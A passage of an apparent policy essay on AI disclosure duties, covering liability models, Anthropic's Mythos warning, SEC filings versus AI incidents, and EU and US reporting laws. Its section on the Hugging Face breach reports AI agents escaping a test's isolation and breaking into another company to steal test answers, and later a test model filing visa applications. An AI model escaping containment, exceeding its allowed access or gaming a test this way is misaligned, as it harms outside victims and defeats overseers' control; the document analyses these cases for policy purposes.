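Under strict liability, buyers in the example know the firm will compensate them, so they will pay 100 whatever the risk, and publishing a result does not change the price. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules then have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to learn about the harm, because it pays the compensation. If it can repair the larger harm for 20, it does so under either rule, and a test is again worth 5.

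A negligence rule does not have this effect in their model. Firms take the care that courts expect, so they do not pay for the remaining harm. Buyers bear that harm and want to know about it, so the earlier comparison between compulsory and voluntary disclosure still applies.

Strict liability can give a firm a reason to disclose risks that buyers can guard against. If the firm has to pay for injuries, it benefits when buyers know how to avoid them, for example by taking a drug only with meals. A developer that had to pay for a chatbot's medical errors would likewise have a reason to tell a hospital which answers its staff should check.

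These results depend on the firm paying for all of the harm. Friehe and Schulte (2017) find that a firm that is not fully liable may test too little, although firms can also test too much under either full or limited liability. A small developer whose model helped cause a disaster might go bankrupt before it had compensated everyone. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* concludes that whether a disclosure duty works better than liability depends partly on whether the firm faces substantial liability.

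Market pressure also fails when the buyer and the victim are different people. If strangers suffer the harm in the example and the firm owes them nothing, buyers have no financial reason to pay less than 100. The firm then loses no money by staying silent and would not recover the cost of a test or a repair. A published warning is still useful if someone who reads it can prevent the harm. For a computer security flaw, that person may be the engineer who maintains the software.

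### Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

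Anthropic withheld the model from general release because attackers could have used the same abilities to exploit flaws before anyone repaired them. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits for defensive work. For unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the details so that it could later prove what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime.

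Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, defended the restriction. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported an accusation that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made on a podcast. Anthropic's warning could have been both accurate and good publicity. Software makers learned from it that they had flaws to fix, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model capable of finding them.

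In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who could apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks on security work. Existing members of Project Glasswing would move to one of these levels.

### How a warning can speed up a rival

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the Mythos episode to introduce a model of the same dilemma. In the model, a laboratory tests its AI and may find proof of a danger. It also knows whether it has reached a technical milestone that puts it ahead of a rival that could still catch up. It then decides whether to warn the public. A warning proves that the danger exists and lets defenders act, but contains no direct information about the laboratory's progress.

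The rival sees whether the developer has issued a warning, then decides whether to speed up its own research. A warning confirms the danger, which gives the rival a reason to be careful. But advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous findings, so a warning also suggests that the developer may be ahead. If that is likely enough, the rival gains by trying to catch up.

The following example uses Ding's equations with different, hypothetical numbers.

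| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of laboratories with a dangerous finding that are ahead | 0.6 |
| u | Lowest probability of the sender being ahead at which it pays the rival to speed up | 0.4 |
| K_L | Sender's loss if the rival speeds up and the sender is not ahead | 1 |
| K_H | Sender's loss if the rival speeds up and the sender is ahead | 2 |
| C | Highest cost of preparing a warning; costs are spread evenly between 0 and C | 5 |
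| b | Sender's reward for warning, including better defences and any subsidy | 1.4, then 2.1 |
| x | Probability that the rival speeds up after a warning | Calculated below |

A laboratory issues a warning if the reward, b, exceeds the cost of preparing the warning plus the loss it expects from its rival's response. This expected loss is K_H × x for laboratories that are ahead and K_L × x for the others. The proportion that issue warnings is (b − K_H × x) ÷ C among laboratories that are ahead and (b − K_L × x) ÷ C among the others. Laboratories that are ahead keep quiet more often because they have more to lose.

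With a reward of 1.4, the rival speeds up after only some warnings, and exactly 40% of warnings come from laboratories that are ahead. Above that share, speeding up benefits the rival. If the rival never sped up, laboratories of both types would warn equally often, so 60% of warnings would come from laboratories that were ahead, and the rival would do better to speed up. If it always sped up, a laboratory that was ahead would expect warning to bring a loss of 2 and a reward of only 1.4, so it would say nothing. The rival would then have no reason to respond to the remaining warnings.

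Ding calculates a reward, written b†, at which the rival would always speed up:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u)

b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) ÷ 0.2 = 2.8

Below that reward, the chance that the rival speeds up is x = b ÷ b†, which is 50% at a reward of 1.4 and 75% at a reward of 2.1. The next table covers 1,000 laboratories that have made dangerous findings.

| | Reward of 1.4 | Reward of 2.1 |
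|---|---|---|
| Warnings from the 600 laboratories that are ahead | 48 | 72 |
| Warnings from the other 400 | 72 | 108 |
| All warnings | 120 | 180 |
| Share of warnings from laboratories that are ahead | 40% | 40% |
| Probability that a warning speeds up the rival | 50% | 75% |
| Warnings followed by a speed-up | 60 | 135 |

The larger reward increases the number of warnings by half but more than doubles the number of speed-ups. Anyone looking only at the published warnings would miss this, because the mix of senders does not change.

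Whether the extra warnings make anyone safer depends on how much they help defenders. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by three percentage points and a speed-up raises it by four. If we apply these numbers to the figures here, a warning with a 50% chance of a speed-up lowers the risk by one percentage point on average. At 75%, the two effects cancel out.

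Ding finds that a warning cannot raise the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward for giving it is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory would then warn only if it expected the better defences to outweigh the danger from a faster race. Subsidies, good publicity and safe harbours give it another reason to warn, so it may do so even when the warning raises the risk. A moderate subsidy can still reduce risk if the laboratory would suffer little from an accident itself, because it would otherwise give too few warnings. The possibility that extra rewards raise risk is a problem for the two-rule approach, which relies on giving developers more reasons to disclose.

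### Confidential reports

A laboratory could instead tell defenders privately. If the report doesn't leak, the rival learns nothing and has no new reason to speed up. But a private report may reach fewer of the people who need it.

Ding also considers laboratories that can choose between warning the public and reporting confidentially. Suppose a public warning earns a reward of 2.1 and a confidential report earns 1.8, because the report reaches fewer defenders. If some laboratories still warn publicly, the probability that a public warning speeds up the rival falls from 75% to (2.1 − 1.8) ÷ 2, or 15%. Of the 1,000 laboratories with dangerous findings, 260 now warn the public and 112 report confidentially. Only 39 public warnings speed up the rival, compared with 135 before, and defenders hear about more than twice as many dangers.

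Confidential reporting helps because it lets laboratories that are ahead report without alerting the rival. If a government adds the same subsidy to confidential and public reporting, the difference between the two rewards stays the same, so a larger subsidy no longer makes a speed-up more likely. But customers and the public do not see the confidential reports, so a bank choosing between two models would know no more than before about which was safer.

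### How far to trust the model of rivals

Nobody has measured the rewards and losses in the equations, so they do not forecast what AI companies will do. They also describe only one warning and one rival. If there are many rivals with different costs, a higher reward still increases both the number of warnings and the chance of a speed-up, but the share of warnings from laboratories that are ahead rises slightly. If the sender's lead were too large for a rival to overcome, a warning could discourage the rival rather than make it speed up.

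The model also leaves out the laboratory's choice of whether to test. A higher reward for reporting might encourage more testing, and the benefit of that could outweigh the harm from a faster race. Ding notes that compulsory reporting may change which tests companies run, citing a 2026 article by Friehe and Schulte on the subject. Ding suggests finding out which results companies withhold by comparing their public warnings with compulsory, confidential records of their tests, held by an oversight body or outside evaluator.

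The Mythos episode does not show that a warning speeds up competitors. Anthropic published the model's test scores along with the warning, so rivals did not have to guess at its abilities. OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access to security tools a week later, but the programme had been running since February, and Ding acknowledges that one cannot tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement affected the timing. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics is a better example of a company responding to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it began a focused effort on the problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

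In 2019, the FDA ended an exemption that had let some manufacturers keep reports of medical device failures from the public, and it released 6 million reports. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%. Firms responded mainly to what they learned about competitors' products, rather than to losing the ability to withhold information about their own. The devices they did introduce were less novel but safer and of higher quality.

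The difference may be that a report that a competitor's device has injured patients shows other firms a design or market to avoid, while a report that a competitor's AI can break into computers also shows them that a valuable ability is within reach. A law could therefore treat reports of failures differently from warnings about new abilities. The case for prompt publication is stronger for failures, while warnings about abilities may sometimes be safer if shared confidentially.

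### Comparing company filings with 1,901 AI incidents

American securities law offers a partial test of whether companies disclose AI risks when required to. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. This duty covers harm to outsiders only if it could also hurt the company financially.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used two language models to sort the incidents and the risks mentioned in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination and security vulnerabilities. A human coder checked samples and agreed closely with the main model. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the company's filings from before the incident with its next regular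 filing.

In 950 of these cases, or 50%, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both before and after. In 99 cases it disclosed the risk only after the incident.

Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to independent news media. For example, when Gemini, a chatbot from Google's parent company Alphabet, told a student to die in November 2024, Alphabet's filings already mentioned that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or afterwards.

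Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because some companies disclose more than others. Among the 13 companies involved in both system failures and harms to society, the gap in prior disclosure was still 52 percentage points. This is consistent with companies disclosing harms that may cost them money. Customers may leave after a system failure, while damage to public debate seldom gives any one person a claim against the company.

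The share of incidents whose risk type was missing from the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, however, the share has been 96% since the start of 2024. The researchers could not separate the effect of new laws from that of ChatGPT's release, after which companies began to disclose many types of AI risk at around the same time.

Counting risk types probably makes disclosure look better than it is, because a filing counts as a match if it mentions the same kind of harm, even if it describes the product or the danger poorly. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. The result also depends on how broadly one defines a risk type. The share missing is 50% with 24 categories, 42% with seven broad ones, and 26% if a mention of any AI harm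 counts as a match.

The study also cannot show that companies deliberately hid what they knew. The researchers could see what a company published, but not its test results or its private estimate of the cost. A company may legally leave out a harm that is too small to matter to its investors. The databases rely largely on news coverage, so they omit near misses and other events that never became public.

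The sample fits the debate about general-purpose models only loosely. It includes task-specific products such as Tesla's driver assistance, which accounted for all 36 system failures that filings covered between 2016 and 2019. It excludes companies that did not file with the SEC during the study, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

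Allmendinger and colleagues propose that companies disclose serious effects on other people even when investors would not lose money. They also suggest that public authorities could use fines to turn such harms into financial risks, which companies would then have to report to investors. Like strict liability in Polinsky and Shavell's model, the fines would make companies bear a cost that previously fell on others.

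More disclosure would not necessarily mean more information. Before 2011, American companies' warnings about cybersecurity predicted reasonably well which of them would later suffer a breach. After the SEC issued guidance that year, many companies added such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became a weaker predictor. AI warnings have spread even faster, from 12% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The evidence for disclosing specific facts is better. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies reduced differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those differences public.

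## What general-purpose developers must disclose, and how the duties have worked

A general duty to mention risks can produce vague warnings, as American companies' financial filings show. The newer laws on general-purpose models require specifics, such as test results, safeguards and accidents. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and six companies have made voluntary promises to the White House. Under all of these schemes, a developer can release its model without a regulator's approval, whereas Transpara needed FDA clearance.

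### What developers prepare under EU law

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to developers of all general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on how they built and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission issued a standard form for this summary in July 2025, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Developers of open-source models do not have to provide the documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

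Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the AI Office published a code of practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, and its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to *EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but according to the European Commission's *AI Act Documents*, it is not conclusive evidence. A company that does not sign has to show compliance another way.

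The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits a signatory to these steps:

1. The company writes a safety framework, which defines levels of risk and the safeguards each level needs. It finishes this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.
2. It runs quick tests at set points during development and a full risk assessment before release.
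3. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
4. By the day of release, it gives the AI Office a model report. It can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report.
5. It updates the report if new facts seriously weaken its case for accepting the risks. For its most capable models on the market, it does so at least every six months, with some exceptions.

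In the model report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It includes all test results that bear on these risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can use the samples to check the company's summary against what the model did. The company also attaches any available reports by outside evaluators, or justifies using none, and describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It can black out parts of the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it.

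Polinsky and Shavell's analysis suggested that companies may test less if they have to publish what they find. The code reduces this problem by requiring both the tests and the report, so a signatory cannot avoid a bad result by not testing. But each company still decides how much risk it will accept, and the AI Office has to judge whether that decision was reasonable.

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office. Signatories publish shortened versions of the framework and the model report where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

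### Reporting serious incidents to the AI Office

The code sets deadlines for reporting a serious incident, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
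- **Ten days** for a death
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the developer is doing in response. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and describe any related pattern, such as earlier near misses. If a developer learns on 1 March that someone has stolen a model's weights, its first report is due by 6 March. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June.

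The official form for these reports dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Developers do not have to file it for a near miss. Under the code, however, a near miss can oblige a signatory to update its model report, so the AI Office may learn of some failures that harmed nobody.

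### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Its powers to request information, gain access to a model or order a recall began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal request for information to specify what the Commission wants, why and by when, and to mention the fines for a misleading answer. The developer or its representative must reply. *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request or supplies false information. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

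The two limits are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion. The fixed sum matters more for start-ups, because a developer with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to three-quarters of that amount.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must follow this framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report but don't need a framework.

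Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

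Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already said they did. But a company that breaks a promise in its framework now risks a penalty as well as bad publicity, and a competitor can no longer gain an advantage by promising nothing.

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. The original bill differed markedly from California's law, but a March 2026 amendment closely aligned the two, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties begin in January 2027.

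Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two, according to the accounting firm KPMG. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* identifies an audit as the main addition. An auditor can compare what a developer published with its internal records, which a reader of its website cannot do. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

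### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company xAI signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

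The accord gave no deadlines, but after meeting the President's AI task force in December, the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

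An auditor with full access could learn far more than a reader of a published framework. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the accord has no penalty for a company that limits auditors' access or ignores their findings. Companies varied widely in how well they kept earlier voluntary commitments, made to the White House in 2023. On a scale measuring what 16 of the signatories had publicly shown by the end of 2024, OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%.

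In October the task force also told companies to report and immediately correct any "rogue" behaviour by their models, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. One of the task force's leaders is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

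Outsiders have had trouble judging the federal government's role. In August the White House declined to publish a framework for evaluating new models that it had reviewed with developers. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A developer might tell the centre things it would not publish, but the public has less reason to trust the centre's conclusions if political staff can influence them.

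The table compares the four schemes for the largest developers. Illinois largely follows California, apart from the audit.

| | EU | California | New York | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | Training data summary; shortened safety documents where necessary | Safety framework; report on each new model | Much the same as in California | Timetable for technical controls |
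| What they send to the government | Full model report; serious incidents | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | No fixed list; the task force wants reports of rogue behaviour |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | None in the accord |
| Who checks | AI Office | Attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Auditors the companies hire |
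| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

### Making it safer to report

A developer that reports an incident gives regulators, and perhaps people suing it, information they might not have found themselves. To reassure developers, the EU's code of practice states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firm act legal compares this to European data protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a sanction. The firm adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

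The statement offers limited protection. The AI Office should not treat a report by itself as proof of fault, but the statement does not prevent it from investigating the facts in the report and fining the company for what it finds. This may reassure a company with a minor incident, but one that knows it ignored an obvious danger still has a reason to keep quiet, even though hiding the incident would add a second violation.

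Confidentiality also makes reporting less risky for developers. The AI Act obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, from the free-market think tank R Street, warns that published documents could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. California lets developers remove such details if they describe in general terms what they removed and explain why.

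Secrecy can also keep a report from people who could act on it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise restrictions in some state laws on sharing companies' assessments of their internal models. A report about a threat to national security is of little use if the state agency that receives it cannot pass it to the federal government. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would fit Ding's model of competing laboratories, in which confidential reports inform defenders without alerting rivals.

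### Who can blow the whistle

Employees can reveal what their company does not report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

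Critics say the whistleblower protections cover too few people. They apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an outside contractor does not, and an engineer on another team who comes across the same test results may not. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, whatever their job, so the gap matters most for dangers that break no law, which are common when few rules exist. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

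The EU code of practice's examples of a healthy safety culture include a policy of not retaliating against people who share information about systemic risks with the authorities. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter considered existing legal protections inadequate. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they recommended a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and set response times. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. An employee outside the EU can use such a whistleblower tool but may still depend on local law for protection against dismissal.

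### Proposals for safe harbours

None of these laws guarantees that a developer will avoid a penalty by reporting its own violation. American aviation has offered this kind of protection for decades. Pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could cover near misses and faults that a developer finds in its own safeguards, but exclude deliberate violations.

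Arnold and Llerena propose more modest changes. Governments could let companies combine their reports and remove their names, so officials learn about a problem without punishing whoever found it. For most incidents, a company could send a short notice first and a full report after it has dealt with the problem. Developers could also report at regular intervals rather than before each release, when they may rush their tests to meet a launch date. The EU's six-monthly updates and California's quarterly summaries already work partly this way.

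Arnold and Llerena argue that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, the law must also set a minimum standard for those assessments, because otherwise the company can avoid reporting by assessing less.

Other proposals would reward developers for following a standard. The original version of California's SB 813 of 2025 would have given a developer a defence against some injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified its model. Such a defence gives developers a reason to seek certification, but it could leave injured people without compensation if the certifying body sets a low standard to attract customers.

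Outside testers also need protection, and in 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on developers to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. This promise places little burden on developers, and outside testing does not depend on a developer's willingness to report on itself, although outsiders can usually test only publicly available models.

### How much developers published before enforcement began

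The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 developers on how much they disclosed about their data, models, risks and effects. The average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

The researchers changed the criteria and the group of companies between the two editions, so part of the fall may not reflect a change in behaviour. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything the index covers. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value documentation more than the public does. The index came out in December 2025, before California's law took effect and long before the EU could impose fines, so it measures what companies disclosed under little legal pressure. It also counts only public information, so it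 would exclude a detailed report made only to the AI Office.

### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. It also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose developers in the EU, describes the relationship between the office and developers before the requests as very cooperative. The office now expects companies to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, prepared their documentation and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

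The requests are evidence that the AI Office is using its powers, but not that the answers were complete or that any model became safer. Requesting information is also the AI Office's least intrusive power. To check an answer about a model's dangerous abilities, the AI Office may have to run its own tests, which requires specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

The chairs raised this problem in July 2025. They praised the AI Office's technical staff but wrote that there were "not many" of them and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines. They wanted 100 people in the unit responsible for AI safety and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it had used higher pay and faster hiring to recruit experts from leading developers, although it had no regulation to enforce. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser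 to support its testing.

The amount of work depends on how many companies the rules cover. The chairs drafted the safety chapter assuming that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, but that number could soon be higher as more models pass the computing threshold.

### The breach at Hugging Face

The best-known incident of 2026 showed how much the reporting laws leave out. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its agents during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents ran on two models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the agents from the internet. They got out and, apparently without being told to, broke into Hugging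 Face to get the test answers.

Arnold and Llerena call this the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. OpenAI published its summary voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena think the law arguably did not require it to report anything.

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach caused no such harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if all of these conditions hold:

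- **Deception.** The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got around restrictions and used stolen answers, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide this from OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish the task.
- **Setting.** The deception happens outside a test designed to produce it. This condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and did not plan an attack on a real company.
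- **Danger.** The incident demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage was limited and far removed from mass injury.

An AI system that escapes a test and attacks another company arguably does demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, even if it does little damage the first time. But a company has to decide whether to report before that question is settled, and it has an interest in deciding that the law does not apply. An investigator may also need the missing details to judge whether the model deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce such information rather than depend on someone already having it. They want companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even when nobody was hurt.

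### Why the EU's duty was uncertain too

The EU's duty to report incidents already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The Commission now can, but two other doubts remain.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A break-in at a software platform does not clearly fit any of these categories. The code of practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them, but it is voluntary. Latham & Watkins also note that it leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

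The other doubt is whether the Act covers unreleased models. Its duties generally apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. But the code also covers a model's development before release, and the Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market if they are essential to a product. A hacking test in a laboratory is not obviously such a use. If the unreleased model had been the only model to carry out the attack, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

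The same questions arose again in October 2026, when a State Department spokesman said that a test model from Anthropic had submitted visa applications. The case led to the White House task force's instruction to report rogue behaviour, and Stan reports that the task force's leaders warned AI companies against "delayed notification". The Commission could impose fines by then, but a false or unwanted visa application in the United States fits the Act's list of harms no better than the breach at Hugging Face did. It would probably also fall outside the state laws, unless the model had deceived Anthropic in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

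Coverage would have greatly changed what officials learned about the breach. According to Arnold and Llerena, state law requires little more than the date and a short description. They list questions that OpenAI's public summary left open, such as how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice and when it told Hugging Face. A full report under the EU's code would answer many of these, because it must describe the chain of events, the inputs to the model and the safeguards that failed.

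### Paperwork or evidence

In November 2025, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* argued that California's law requires companies to produce documents but does not require safety. A company could publish a framework admitting that the company does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Because no outsider has to verify what a company writes, ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.

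The criticism is largely correct about the text of the law. A developer may comply while openly accepting a high risk, and a more cautious one may violate the law by missing its own ambitious target, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Illinois' audit addresses the lack of verification but does not by itself set a minimum level of safety. The EU goes further because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them.

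*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the California approach as a first step. It argues that legislators may lock bad rules into law if they act too early, but people may suffer serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators need to write better rules. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

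One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has moved to OpenAI. The report nonetheless identifies gaps in California's approach. The state still needs more organisations able to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will take over AI research.

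The defence depends on developers having to report the events legislators could learn from. The Hugging Face breach was such an event, but the state laws probably did not require a report. It became public because there was a victim outside OpenAI. OpenAI spoke only after Hugging Face did, so nobody can tell what it would have disclosed otherwise.

The public discussion that followed supported the case for disclosure. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, including employees of rival developers, with using the few facts available to raise many of the important questions. The EU's model reports will contain much more detail, but few people outside the AI Office will see them, so its staff will have to do most of the analysis.

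Disclosure can also change behaviour directly, as it did when American mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Mining injuries are easy to count and compare, but under the state laws each AI developer chooses its own tests and definition of acceptable risk. This makes it hard to tell a careful company from one that only writes good documents. Legislators could make the documents more useful by requiring a few common measurements, such as the time taken to detect a breach or the share of tests in which a safeguard failed.

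From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. It will be the first official count under any of the state laws. A low number would be hard to interpret, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face could happen repeatedly without being counted.

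## Who is responsible for use when others build on a model

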